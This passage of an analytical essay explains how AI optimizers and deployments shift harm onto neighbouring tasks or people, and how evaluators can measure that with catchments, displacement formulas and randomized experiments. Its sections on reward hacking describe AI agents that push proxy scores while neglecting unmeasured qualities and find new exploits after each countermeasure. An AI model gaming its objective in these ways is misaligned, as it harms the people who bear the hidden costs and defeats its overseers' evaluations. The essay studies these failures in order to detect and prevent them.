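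When the measured task uses new or idle resources, the sign of the link determines whether improving that task harms the neighbouring task (displacement) or helps it (diffusion). When the measured task takes resources from its neighbour, a helpful link produces diffusion only if its benefit outweighs the loss of those resources. Both effects may have occurred in the English hospital bonus scheme described earlier.

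### When the optimizer doesn't stop

The move to 10/0 may look like an extreme case picked to make a point, but it is where a thorough optimizer ends up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a wide class of problems. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a *proxy*, a stand-in goal that covers only some of them. They assume that:

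- the human wants more of every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it covers;
- all attributes draw on the same limited resources, so that lowering one makes room to raise another;
- each attribute has a fixed lowest level;
- the robot keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a measured one, so it would not have finished optimizing.

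This argument can fail when the tasks are linked. In the second half of the table, the unmeasured part ends at 2.24 instead of zero because each hour spent on new requests also raises its minimum. The theorem rules this out by assuming a fixed minimum. Whether the theorem applies to a real system depends largely on whether the system can reduce the unmeasured part without lowering its own score.

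Roughly, the second theorem is that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily badly off if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all limited by users' attention and screen space. The designers reward revenue and engagement. In the simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. It eventually fell below that point whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

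This isn't a general proof that partial scores do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a case with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. An optimizer that pursues only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25 wherever it starts. That is a loss if the world began with three of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it began with two of each, for a total of 4, because beauty couldn't fall far enough to cancel the extra happiness. Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any world with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can plainly do harm there.

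Neth replaces the condition with a simpler one, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, a thorough optimizer eventually makes things worse than they were. The ten-hour team meets this condition without the link, since no day with zero hours on the backlog is worth more than 3.16, and the team began at 4.47. This test is more useful than the original because we can ask people who know the neighbour whether things would be worse than now if the omitted attribute got as bad as it can get, whatever we gained in return.

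Neither version shows how quickly the harm arrives, and an optimizer that stops early may do very little harm. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems that respond partly to the score and partly to what their designers want. If the two count equally in the ten-hour example, the system settles on eight hours for new requests and two for the backlog. The score rises from 2.24 to 2.83, and the true value falls from 4.47 to 4.24. Moving the last two hours to new requests adds another 0.33 to the score but lowers the true value by 1.08, nearly five times the loss from moving the first three.

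Wang and Huang prove that such a system always gives the unmeasured qualities less effort than the ideal division would, or at most the same amount. This does not by itself establish displacement, because the proof compares the system with an ideal rather than with the situation before anyone introduced it. An unmeasured quality can get less effort than it ideally should and still get more than it did before. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on effort put into related measured ones, though they expect some neglect to remain unless the relation is perfect.

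Wang and Huang's other main result is about AI agents with many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair can go wrong in its own way, for instance when the agent passes one tool's output wrongly to another. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that anyone measures shrinks towards zero. The count seems right, but it gives every quality equal weight. If most pairs of tools hardly matter, a small share of the qualities could include nearly everything important. Wang and Huang propose a fair test, giving the same model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured work gets worse, but leave it to future work.

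### Costs that other people pass on

In all of these models, the optimizer moves the cost directly. For example, when the booking tool requests a nurse, Clinic B loses her. Costs can also move because other people or systems respond to the optimizer, as burglars respond to patrols. Patients at Clinic B might give up on waiting and go to the emergency department, making it more crowded even though the tool took no action there. Other AI agents can also respond, for example by competing for the same appointment slots.

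*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) uses the economists' word *externality* for a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the process. One of its examples combines the two routes. A company wants staff to waste less time at the water cooler, so it assigns each person a time slot. The queue shrinks, but colleagues in different slots no longer run into each other, and they share fewer ideas. The schedule causes that loss directly. Some employees may then become unhappy and leave, and customers may get worse service. These effects arise only because people respond to the schedule. *Rethinking Optimization* also mentions a possible benefit, more privacy for employees.

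Nokhiz and colleagues trace such effects to three failings in the people who set up an optimization. The managers in the water-cooler example did not know what their staff valued. A company that trains a hiring tool on past decisions may be wrong about how fair those decisions were, as with Amazon's recruiting system, which turned out to be biased against women. Other organisations care too much about immediate results. Nokhiz and colleagues propose adding the missing effects to the objective, with a cost and a benefit for each pair of employees who might meet. An office of 200 people has 19,900 such pairs, and I doubt that any company could assign sensible values to each.

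The two routes need different evidence. A record of the booking tool's requests would show where the nurses went, but nothing about the patients who left for the emergency department. Those patients might not leave until after several months of long waits, so a trial that ends after a few weeks would miss much of the second kind of cost. So would a simulation in which everyone else behaves as before. Responses can also reduce harm, as when Clinic B hires another nurse. Neth acknowledges that the model omits strategic responses and unrelated events, and that this makes it hard to tell why true value is falling, even for someone who can see the decline.

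### How far an optimizer resembles an offender

So far, the comparison with crime has put the AI system in the role of the police, improving one place while harm turns up in another. An AI agent can also be in the burglar's position. If a developer blocks one way of getting a high score, the agent may find another, much as a burglar may try the back window when the front door has a new lock.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, asked which criminological theories fit AI agents that broke rules. They judged that the best fit is *routine activity theory*, in which a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory takes the supply of offenders as given without explaining their motives, so it can be applied without assuming anything about what an AI agent wants. Rational choice theories fit only partly. Agents do compare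 options and change tactics, but the developer and the victim suffer the consequences of misconduct, not the agent. Theories that attribute crime to poor self-control predict impulsive behaviour, but the agents were notably persistent.

These judgements rest on incidents that companies and investigators chose to disclose, with no set of well-behaved agents for comparison, so Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the translations are plausible, not that they have tested them. They conclude that developers should check for displacement after every countermeasure, because blocking one route tends to produce new ones.

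Criminologists' three main predictors of displacement also have rough counterparts in AI, though this is an analogy, not a finding. An offender's motivation would correspond to optimization pressure, or how long and hard a process searches for a higher score. The theorems support this comparison, since the harm in them grows as the search continues. But unlike offenders, some of whom get discouraged and stop, an optimizer with a fixed goal continues until it runs out of time or computing power. Developers can also reduce the pressure by shortening the search, while the police have no similar way to reduce a drug user's need for money.

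Clarke and Weisburd's explanations for diffusion of benefits depend on offenders not knowing where the extra patrols end. An AI system in training may make thousands of attempts and learn from its score exactly where the checking stops. I therefore expect less of this diffusion from AI systems than from offenders, except where a system has had little chance to learn the boundary.

Familiarity would correspond to how close a new solution is to those the system has already learned. Many training methods change a system in small steps, so it is plausible that a new way of raising the score will usually resemble an old one. But this resemblance is much less useful for locating harm than familiarity is for locating crime. A burglar who stays close to home has victims close to home, while a small change in an AI system's method can affect people unconnected to those it affected before. For example,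 a scheduling tool that starts giving one extra point to short appointments has barely changed, but the harm may now fall on patients who need an interpreter.

Nearby opportunity is the easiest of the three to apply to AI systems. It corresponds to the optimizer's unmeasured options, such as drawing on a shared pool of nurses or using a tool whose use nobody checks. An evaluator can at least begin to list these.

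The analogy fails most seriously on how much harm moves. Crime displacement is usually partial, but the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps trading away the omitted attribute until none is left. A real AI system might do either, depending on how soon it runs out of trades that improve its objective and when someone stops it. The reassuring averages from policing are therefore no reason to expect only partial displacement from AI.

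### Fixes, and why they fall short

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the second, the human keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. When the support team has reached 8/2, for example, another hour is worth twice as much on the backlog as on new requests, so the human should start rewarding work on the backlog. The second remedy works only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. If the robot may destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Under some further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

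Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything, which both remedies require. Nobody can hold the backlog constant, or know when it has become more valuable than new requests, without measuring it. Neth suggests a more modest approach: stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting worse, but the evaluator may lack even that if the harm arrives late or falls on people the evaluator never hears from.

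*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes one way to make an agent avoid side effects without listing them in advance. At each step, the method compares the situation after the agent's action with the situation if the agent had done nothing. It looks at which states the agent could still reach from each, giving less weight to those that would take longer. The agent loses points for every state that its action has made harder to reach. Breaking a vase therefore brings a larger penalty than moving it, because the agent can put a moved vase back but can't restore a broken one.

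A related method, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals after acting with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. It penalises both gains and losses in this ability, which discourages the agent from gaining power it does not need.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their method. It must work out whether each possible state can be reached from every other, which is infeasible for anything as complicated as a hospital, and it needs a simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If a driver does nothing, the car may leave the road and crash, so an agent driving it would face no penalty for causing the same crash. "Follow the road" would be a better standard for a car, but someone would have to devise a new standard for each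 kind of task. The method also counts all states equally, although people care far more about keeping some reachable than others.

Both methods can also miss displaced harm, because they measure what the *agent* can still do, and harm to a neighbour need not reduce that. When the booking tool takes a nurse from Clinic B for the morning, she can return in the afternoon, so almost every future state remains within reach even though some patients have waited longer. A penalty could reflect those longer waits only if the description of the world included the patients' waiting times, and in that case the hospital could have put those times into the score from the start.

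Work on language-model agents has moved towards checking individual actions, mostly at the evaluation stage, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). ToolEmu, for example, has a language model imitate the agent's tools so that dangerous actions can be found without doing damage. Newer systems control the agent's tool calls while it works. Progent (2025) grants each call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR (2026) blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses training instead, but on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

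These guards don't require comparing every possible state of the world, and they seem well suited to preventing a single disastrous act such as deleting a database. They resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to measure. But displacement often consists of many small acts that are each allowed and easy to reverse, like one more request for a nurse. A guard could limit requests per day. To choose the limit, the hospital would have to know how many nurses Clinic B can spare before its patients start to wait.

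## How to choose the neighbours and calculate the net effect

Suppose the hospital measures the booking tool's effect outside Clinic A. It compares late appointments over two periods of equal length, one before the tool arrives and one after. They fall from 200 to 100 at Clinic A, rise from 100 to 150 at Clinic B, and stay at 200 at Clinic C, the control in another city. The tool seems to have prevented 100 late appointments and caused 50. But this result depends on choosing Clinic B as the neighbour and Clinic C as the control. A different choice could have made the tool look much better or hidden the harm completely.

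### What makes a good catchment

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* sets three criteria for a catchment. The evaluator needs a stated reason to expect a spillover there, the catchment's size should be proportional to the treated area, and it should be free of contamination, meaning other influences that could change the outcome.

Catchments for street crime are usually chosen because they are close by, but distance on a map can mislead. *Anticipated Consequences* (Hamilton-Smith, 2002) describes how the British government's Reducing Burglary Initiative chose catchments for its local projects. In one East Midlands town, the project covered a group of council flats, and local staff believed that most of the burglars were young adults who lived there. Many of the young residents had grown up on an estate across town and often went back to see friends and family,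 so the staff expected burglary to move to that estate sooner than to the next street. Elsewhere in the region, a railway line that looked like a barrier turned out to be half derelict, and burglars used it as a route.

In an AI deployment, the link is usually a shared resource or a person who has to act on the system's output. Clinic B is a neighbour of Clinic A because they share nurses, and would be even if it were ten miles away. A dental practice next door with its own staff would not be a neighbour. For the radiology software described earlier, the neighbours are the other patients in the queue.

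A catchment can also be a group of people who don't share a location. Hamilton-Smith suggests that a project against burglars who specialise in tricking their way into the homes of old people could use everyone aged 60 or over in the wider police division as its catchment. Similarly, if the hospital worries that its tool favours short appointments, it could follow patients who need an interpreter, whichever clinic they attend.

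Hamilton-Smith's rule of thumb is that a catchment should have about as many people as the treated area, and at most twice as many. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, show the problem with larger catchments, using an experiment with extra police patrols in Minneapolis. At one crime hot spot, emergency calls about crime fell by 49 in a year. The surrounding two blocks had 1,116 such calls a year, so if all 49 had moved there, calls would have risen by only about 4%. Two yearly totals of that size commonly differ by 40 or 50 through chance alone, so nobody could have distinguished complete displacement from none.

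The hospital would have the same problem if it used all its other outpatient clinics as the catchment. If they have 2,000 late appointments between them, the 50 extra at Clinic B raise the total by 2.5%, which looks negligible.

A catchment that is too small causes a different error. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, note that displaced crime may then move into the control area, which makes the treated area look better by comparison. Suppose the hospital has no catchment and uses Clinics B and C together as its control. Their late appointments rise from 300 to 350, so the hospital would expect Clinic A's to rise from 200 to about 233 without the tool. It would credit the tool with preventing 133 late appointments instead of 100, and the extra 33 would come entirely from the harm at Clinic B.

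Contamination is hard to avoid with AI because organisations often introduce several tools at once and suppliers update their models while an evaluation is running. If Clinic B starts using an AI note-taker in the same month, a change in its waiting times could come from either tool. If Clinic C buys the booking tool too, it can no longer serve as a control.

Catchments can also contaminate each other. The Minneapolis researchers placed their hot spots far enough apart to keep the patrols separate, but did not leave room for catchments. When Weisburd and Green later drew a two-block catchment around each of the 20 hot spots where calls had fallen significantly, nine of the catchments overlapped. A hospital that gives the tool to two clinics with the same nurse pool has the same problem, because it can't tell which of the two took Clinic B's nurses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing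 accepts that evaluators can't exclude every outside influence, but advises them at least to identify the likely ones and consider how each could affect the result.

### Two formulas

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, the ratio that Ratcliffe and colleagues used for the Philadelphia foot patrols. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as:

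*WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)*

*R* is the number of harmful events in the treated area, *D* the number in the catchment and *C* the number in the control. The subscripts *b* and *a* mean before and after the intervention. Dividing by *C* adjusts for anything that affects all three areas, such as a bad flu season.

For the hospital, the numerator is 150/200 − 100/200 = 0.25, which is positive because Clinic B got worse. The denominator is 100/200 − 200/200 = −0.5, which is negative because Clinic A got better. The quotient is −0.5, meaning that the harm added at Clinic B was half as large as the harm prevented at Clinic A.

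According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a quotient above 0 indicates diffusion of benefits, and a quotient above 1 means the neighbours gained more than the treated area. Between 0 and −1, some harm moved but the intervention still had a net benefit. Below −1, the displaced harm was larger than the gain.

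The second formula, total net effect or TNE, gives the number of harmful events prevented overall:

*TNE = [Rb(Ca/Cb) − Ra] + [Db(Ca/Cb) − Da]*

Each bracket is the number of events expected based on the control minus the number that occurred. Clinic A contributes 200 − 100 = 100 and Clinic B contributes 100 − 150 = −50, so the tool prevented a net 50 late appointments.

The total net effect equals the first bracket multiplied by (1 + WDQ), which here is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The total is zero when WDQ is −1, which is why −1 is the break-even point.

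The choice of control matters as much as the choice of neighbour. In the table below, the counts at Clinics A and B are the same in every row, and only Clinic C's count after the tool arrived changes.

| Late appointments at C afterwards | Prevented at A | Added at B | WDQ | TNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 120 | 40 | −0.33 | 80 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | −0.50 | 50 |
| 180 | 80 | 60 | −0.75 | 20 |
| 150 | 50 | 75 | −1.50 | −25 |

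If Clinic C rises to 220, something was probably making clinics everywhere run later. Clinic B would have got somewhat worse anyway, and Clinic A did better than its own count indicates. If Clinic C falls to 150, lateness was already declining and the tool did more harm than good. This assumes that Clinics A and B would have changed by the same percentage as Clinic C, which the hospital can check against earlier months.

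The formulas also show why an oversized catchment is risky. Take the catchment whose late appointments went from 2,000 to 2,050, and suppose Clinic C's count went from 200 to 205. The hospital would then have expected exactly 2,050 in the catchment, so the quotient is zero and the total net effect is 105. Because of five more late appointments in another city, the calculation no longer shows the harm at Clinic B. With Clinic B alone as the catchment, the same five appointments change the quotient only from −0.50 to −0.45.

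If there are several neighbours, the hospital should calculate the effect on each one before adding them up. Suppose its X-ray department also benefits because Clinic A now sends patients over at a steadier rate, and late X-ray appointments fall from 75 to 50. With Clinic C steady at 200, the total net effect rises from 50 to 75. If the hospital combined Clinic B and the X-ray department into a single catchment, it would report a rise of 25 late appointments, and readers would not learn that the rise at Clinic B was 50. If the two changes had been the same size, the catchment would have shown no change. Weisburd and Green raise this problem for displacement and diffusion within the same few blocks.

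### Where the formulas break down

The quotient means nothing unless the treated area improved, because without a gain inside there is nothing to displace. It also becomes unstable when the gain is small, because it divides by that gain. Both problems occurred when Ratcliffe and Breen used it to evaluate a seven-week patrol operation in Camden, New Jersey, with the rest of the city as the control:

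| | Target area | Catchment | Rest of city | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, during the operation | +7.7% | −53.8% | +6.6% | −108.5 |
| Vehicle crime, during the operation | −5.3% | −2.4% | −43.6% | +2.3 |
| Vehicle crime, afterwards | −31.6% | −7.3% | −30.4% | −42.5 |

The quotient in the first row is −108.5 because the target area changed almost exactly in line with the city, which left a denominator of 0.001. That quotient would normally mean displacement a hundred times larger than the gain, but violent crime in the catchment fell by more than half. In the third row, the denominator was −0.001. The catchment did lag behind the city there, which may indicate some displacement, but not 42 times as much as the gain.

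The second row is the most misleading, because +2.3 looks reasonable. Vehicle crime fell far less in the target area and the catchment than in the rest of the city, so the top and bottom of the fraction were both positive, and so was the quotient. Ratcliffe and Breen describe this as diffusion of benefits, but a neighbouring area that does much worse than the control has not benefited. They also report Bowers and Johnson's view that evaluators should not look for displacement or diffusion when the target area has not improved. Following that rule would have prevented the mistake. An evaluator should check the bottom of the fraction first, and stop if it is positive or close to zero.

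The total net effect doesn't have this problem because it doesn't divide by the gain. But it needs raw counts, whereas the quotient also works with rates. If Clinic A sees many more patients after it gets the tool, its number of late appointments could rise even as the share that start late falls. The hospital would have to adjust for the change in patient numbers before using the total.

Neither formula includes a margin of error. If late appointments are independent, the 95% interval for the hospital's total of 50 is roughly −25 to 125, so the tool may have done net harm. Most of that uncertainty comes from Clinic C, because its 200 late appointments vary by chance and the formula applies that variation to both other clinics. Using ten clinics like Clinic C as the control would narrow the interval to roughly 0 to 100. The true uncertainty is larger, because one slow appointment delays everyone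 booked after it.

Adding up different harms also requires a common unit. Suppose some of Clinic B's patients now give up and leave without seeing a doctor, which the count of late appointments misses. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, explains how to combine different harms using a related measure based on differences in counts instead of ratios. The evaluator calculates the net change for each type of harm, multiplies it by a weight for how bad that harm is, and adds the results. For crime, the weights can come from sentencing data, estimates of what each crime costs the police, or surveys of how serious the public considers it.

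If 15 more patients than expected leave Clinic B, the hospital's net effect is 50 minus 15 times the weight of a lost visit. It is positive if a lost visit is as bad as three late appointments and negative if it is as bad as four. People will disagree about the weight, so it is more useful to report that the sign changes at a weight of about 3.3 than to report a total based on one weight, which would hide the disagreement.

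Heavy weights also make the total less certain. Preventing ten crimes with a weight of 10 and preventing 25 crimes with a weight of 4 both come to 100, but the first total varies more by chance. Wheeler advises leaving out any type of crime with fewer than five cases in any of the counts, even murder, because a large weight doesn't make up for small numbers. A hospital may therefore have to leave deaths out of the sum, in which case it should investigate each one individually.

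### Where to stop

No evaluation can measure every neighbour. The booking tool might affect the emergency department, the families who drive patients to their appointments, and the nurses who now move between clinics. Measuring them all would be expensive and would produce false alarms. If the hospital tests 20 neighbours that the tool doesn't affect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear harmed or helped.

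The objection is correct, but an evaluator can reach a conclusion without measuring every neighbour. The gain inside the boundary indicates how large an effect elsewhere would have to be to matter. If the tool prevented 100 late appointments, a department where it could cause or prevent at most two won't change the conclusion, unless the harm there is of a much more serious kind.

This rule fails when there are many small neighbours, as in Bogotá, where one extra crime for every 59 streets added up to more than the gain. The hospital could then measure the shared resource instead. If the staff rotas show that Clinic A took no more nurse hours from the pool than before, no department lost nurse hours to the clinic, however many departments use the pool. Clinic A might still harm other departments in other ways, so the hospital should report a net effect "across Clinics A and B" and name the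 neighbours it left out.

It is therefore more important to choose the right neighbours than to measure many of them. One way to choose them is to trace how effects pass from one part of a system to the next. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. The system adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. Her moment of stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

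Testing the language model alone would show nothing wrong with its reply, and testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not which component caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to track data and changes in behaviour through each point where components meet. They say this is difficult because different companies control different components, the effects of components can blend inseparably, and AI agents increasingly choose their tools while they work.

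This proposal is untested, but it could supply the stated reason that a catchment requires. In the chatbot's case, the neighbours include the managers who receive the reports and the employees with real crises who now wait while false ones are handled. Tracing data won't find every neighbour, though. For example, the booking tool's log covers the nurses but not the patients waiting for them.

That gap is a reason to measure close to where people feel the harm. In the review of 791 ethical measures discussed earlier, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The HONEST score, one of those measures, gives the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words. Such completions are a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone read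 them or suffered from them. Likewise, the number of nurses who leave Clinic B measures a hazard, and the time its patients wait measures the harm.

Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting results, and hardly any of the papers followed a measure over time. The hospital could do better by deciding beforehand how much extra waiting at Clinic B would count as a problem, and by continuing to measure after the first report. It would still need the staff rotas to link any extra waiting to the tool.

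Evaluators should also name their catchments before the intervention starts. In the burglary projects, Hamilton-Smith's colleagues brought together police and other local agencies during planning, including staff who worked in the area every day, and asked them where burglars would go next. These meetings sometimes exposed weaknesses in a project while there was still time to fix them. In the hospital, the person who assigns the nurses could probably easily identify Clinic B as a catchment.

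Naming the neighbours early also lets the hospital collect Clinic B's records from before the tool arrives, which it may not be able to recover later. And it prevents the hospital from searching through 20 departments afterwards and reporting whichever one supports the answer it wanted.

### Randomizing what the evaluator tests

Naming every catchment publicly has a disadvantage, because a supplier who knows that the hospital will check only Clinic B can protect Clinic B and let the harm fall on the X-ray department. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem for AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They propose keeping developers uncertain about what the test will contain.

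The model has an evaluator, who wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. Each knows about only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them, the developer builds a system, and then the evaluator tests it.

Truong and colleagues first prove that any fixed, published test that leaves out a task can fail. The developer has no reason to work on the missing task, and that task could matter so much that the system with the best score is not the best system for society.

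Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list private, draws one task from it at random and scores the system on that task alone. The developer's best strategy is to do well on average across all the tasks it believes the evaluator might draw. This can protect a task the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer knows about the task and suspects it might be on the list, but it can't protect a task neither of them has thought of. For example, the hospital may not have realised that its tool could delay X-rays. If the supplier has realised this and thinks the hospital might check, it has a reason to prevent the delays.

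How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most:

*4 × B × TV*

*B* is the largest difference in score that any two systems could have on a single task. *TV* is the distance between the developer's estimate of how likely each task is to appear and how much each task matters to society. It is the share of the probability that one would have to move to make the two match. If they match, the loss is zero.

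Suppose that waits at Clinic B and delays in the X-ray department matter equally, but the supplier thinks the hospital has a 55% chance of checking Clinic B and a 45% chance of checking X-rays. The distance is 0.05, so the loss is at most a fifth of *B*. If the supplier thinks the chances are 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2 times *B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing. It gives useful protection only when the developer's beliefs are nearly right, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that measuring those beliefs is not always possible.

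Repeating the test makes it less effective, because each round reveals tasks and the developer learns what the evaluator tends to choose. Even if the developer knows every task and starts with perfect beliefs, the proven limit on the loss grows with each task revealed. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit reaches the largest possible loss by the fourteenth round. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes scores noisier, and halving the noise takes about four times as many tasks.

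The remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding out what it has missed, for example through incident reports and audits, and to shift the test towards those gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on how 48 AI models had answered MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew about only four, so it began with the 90 tasks that needed none of the others. The loss grew round after round when the evaluator never corrected its test, but rose at first and then declined when it did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely correct the test, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

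The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so this result doesn't show that real companies would respond the same way. Correction may be slow in practice. HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

Truong and colleagues study how well a model performs across tasks, but the hospital could adapt their idea to check for harm to neighbours. It could tell the supplier that it will pick one department at random each quarter and examine that department's waiting times. Randomly choosing which clinics get the tool is a separate step that helps to show what the tool caused. A random check gives the people who build the tool a reason to avoid harm they can foresee, but it won't affect a tool that has already learned from Clinic A's score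 unless someone adjusts it. The hospital would also need records for every department from before the tool arrived.

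## Experiments that can detect spillovers from an AI deployment

A company usually measures the effect of new software with an A/B test, which gives the software to a random half of its users and compares them with the other half. Random assignment makes the two halves similar at the start, but one half can still affect the other during the test. If they share nurses, job vacancies or a queue, the comparison can be badly wrong however many users take part.

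### An A/B test in a shared queue

Suppose patients at a hospital wait 60 minutes on average. The hospital lets an AI tool handle a random half of them, and the tool gets its patients seen sooner partly by moving them ahead of the others. Its patients now wait 50 minutes and the others wait 66, so the measured gain is 16 minutes. But the average over all patients is (50 + 66) ÷ 2 = 58 minutes, only 2 minutes better than before.

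This is called *interference*. Treating one unit changes the outcome of another, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated units misleads. The untreated patients are as poor a control as Clinic B was, because without the tool they would have waited 60 minutes, not 66. The test therefore counts six minutes of harm as part of a 16-minute benefit. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but leave the same bias.

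Diffusion of benefits biases the result the other way. If the tool had freed up staff for everyone, patients assigned to it might wait 50 minutes and the others 54. The test would then report a gain of 4 minutes, although the average wait fell by 8. A hospital that relied on A/B tests would therefore choose the tool that saved 2 minutes over the one that saved 8.

Three quantities describe what happened. Each depends on the *saturation*, the share of units in a group that receive the treatment:

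- The *direct effect* is the difference between treated and untreated people at the same saturation. In the first example it is −16 minutes.
- The *spillover on the untreated* is the difference between untreated people in that group and people in comparable groups where nobody gets the treatment. Here it is +6 minutes.
- The *total effect* is the difference between the average for everyone in the group and the average in groups without the treatment. Here it is −2 minutes.

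They are linked by simple arithmetic:

*total effect = spillover on the untreated + saturation × direct effect*

With half the patients treated, this gives 6 + 0.5 × (−16) = −2. An A/B test measures only the direct effect, and only at one saturation. Any gain that came from treated patients overtaking untreated ones will disappear when the hospital extends the tool to everyone, because there will be no untreated patients left to overtake.

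### Randomizing twice

A chain of 30 hospitals could measure the direct, spillover and total effects of an AI tool by randomizing in two stages. It first randomly assigns ten hospitals to use the tool for no patients, ten to use it for half and ten to use it for all. Then, at the hospitals assigned to half, it randomly chooses which patients the tool handles. The direct effect is the difference in average outcomes between the patients the tool handles and the other patients at those hospitals. The spillover is the difference between those other patients and patients at hospitals without the tool. The total effect, at 50% or 100% use, is the difference between the average for all patients at hospitals with that level of use and the average at hospitals without the tool.

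Philipson suggested two-stage experiments in 2000, according to *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017). Hudgens and Halloran proposed the version now called a randomized saturation design in 2008. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes it as a compromise between two older designs, one that treats the same share of every group and one that treats each group completely or not at all. In 2018, Baird, Bohren and colleagues calculated how much statistical power such experiments have.

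The second stage alone is sometimes enough. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* shows that an experiment can identify spillovers as long as every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. In households of three people, tossing a coin for each person produces every mix from none treated to all treated. But in a hospital with 1,000 patients, coin tosses will nearly always treat between 47% and 53% of them. To learn what happens at 10% or 90%, an evaluator has to set those saturations deliberately.

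The groups must also be separate. If patients turned away at one hospital go to another in the experiment, the harm occurs in a group with a different saturation. The design then no longer estimates the effects accurately, as *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) warns.

### What happened to people looking for jobs

The best evidence from two-stage experiments is about help for unemployed people, who compete for vacancies much as patients compete for nurses. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme for people with at least two years of higher education who had been out of stable work for six months. Private agencies gave them intensive counselling, and the government paid an agency in full only if its client found a lasting job and was still employed six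 months later. Like the booking tool's score, this payment did not depend on what happened to people who weren't clients.

The researchers randomly assigned 235 local job markets to offer a counselling programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who in each market would get the offer. After eight months, job seekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who weren't. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no programme, so most of the apparent gain was a loss to the comparison group. By twelve months even the apparent gain had disappeared, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies.

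At 50% saturation, the formula gives a total effect of −2.1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.85 points, meaning eligible job seekers as a whole did slightly worse than if the programme had not existed. This estimate is too uncertain to take literally because the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

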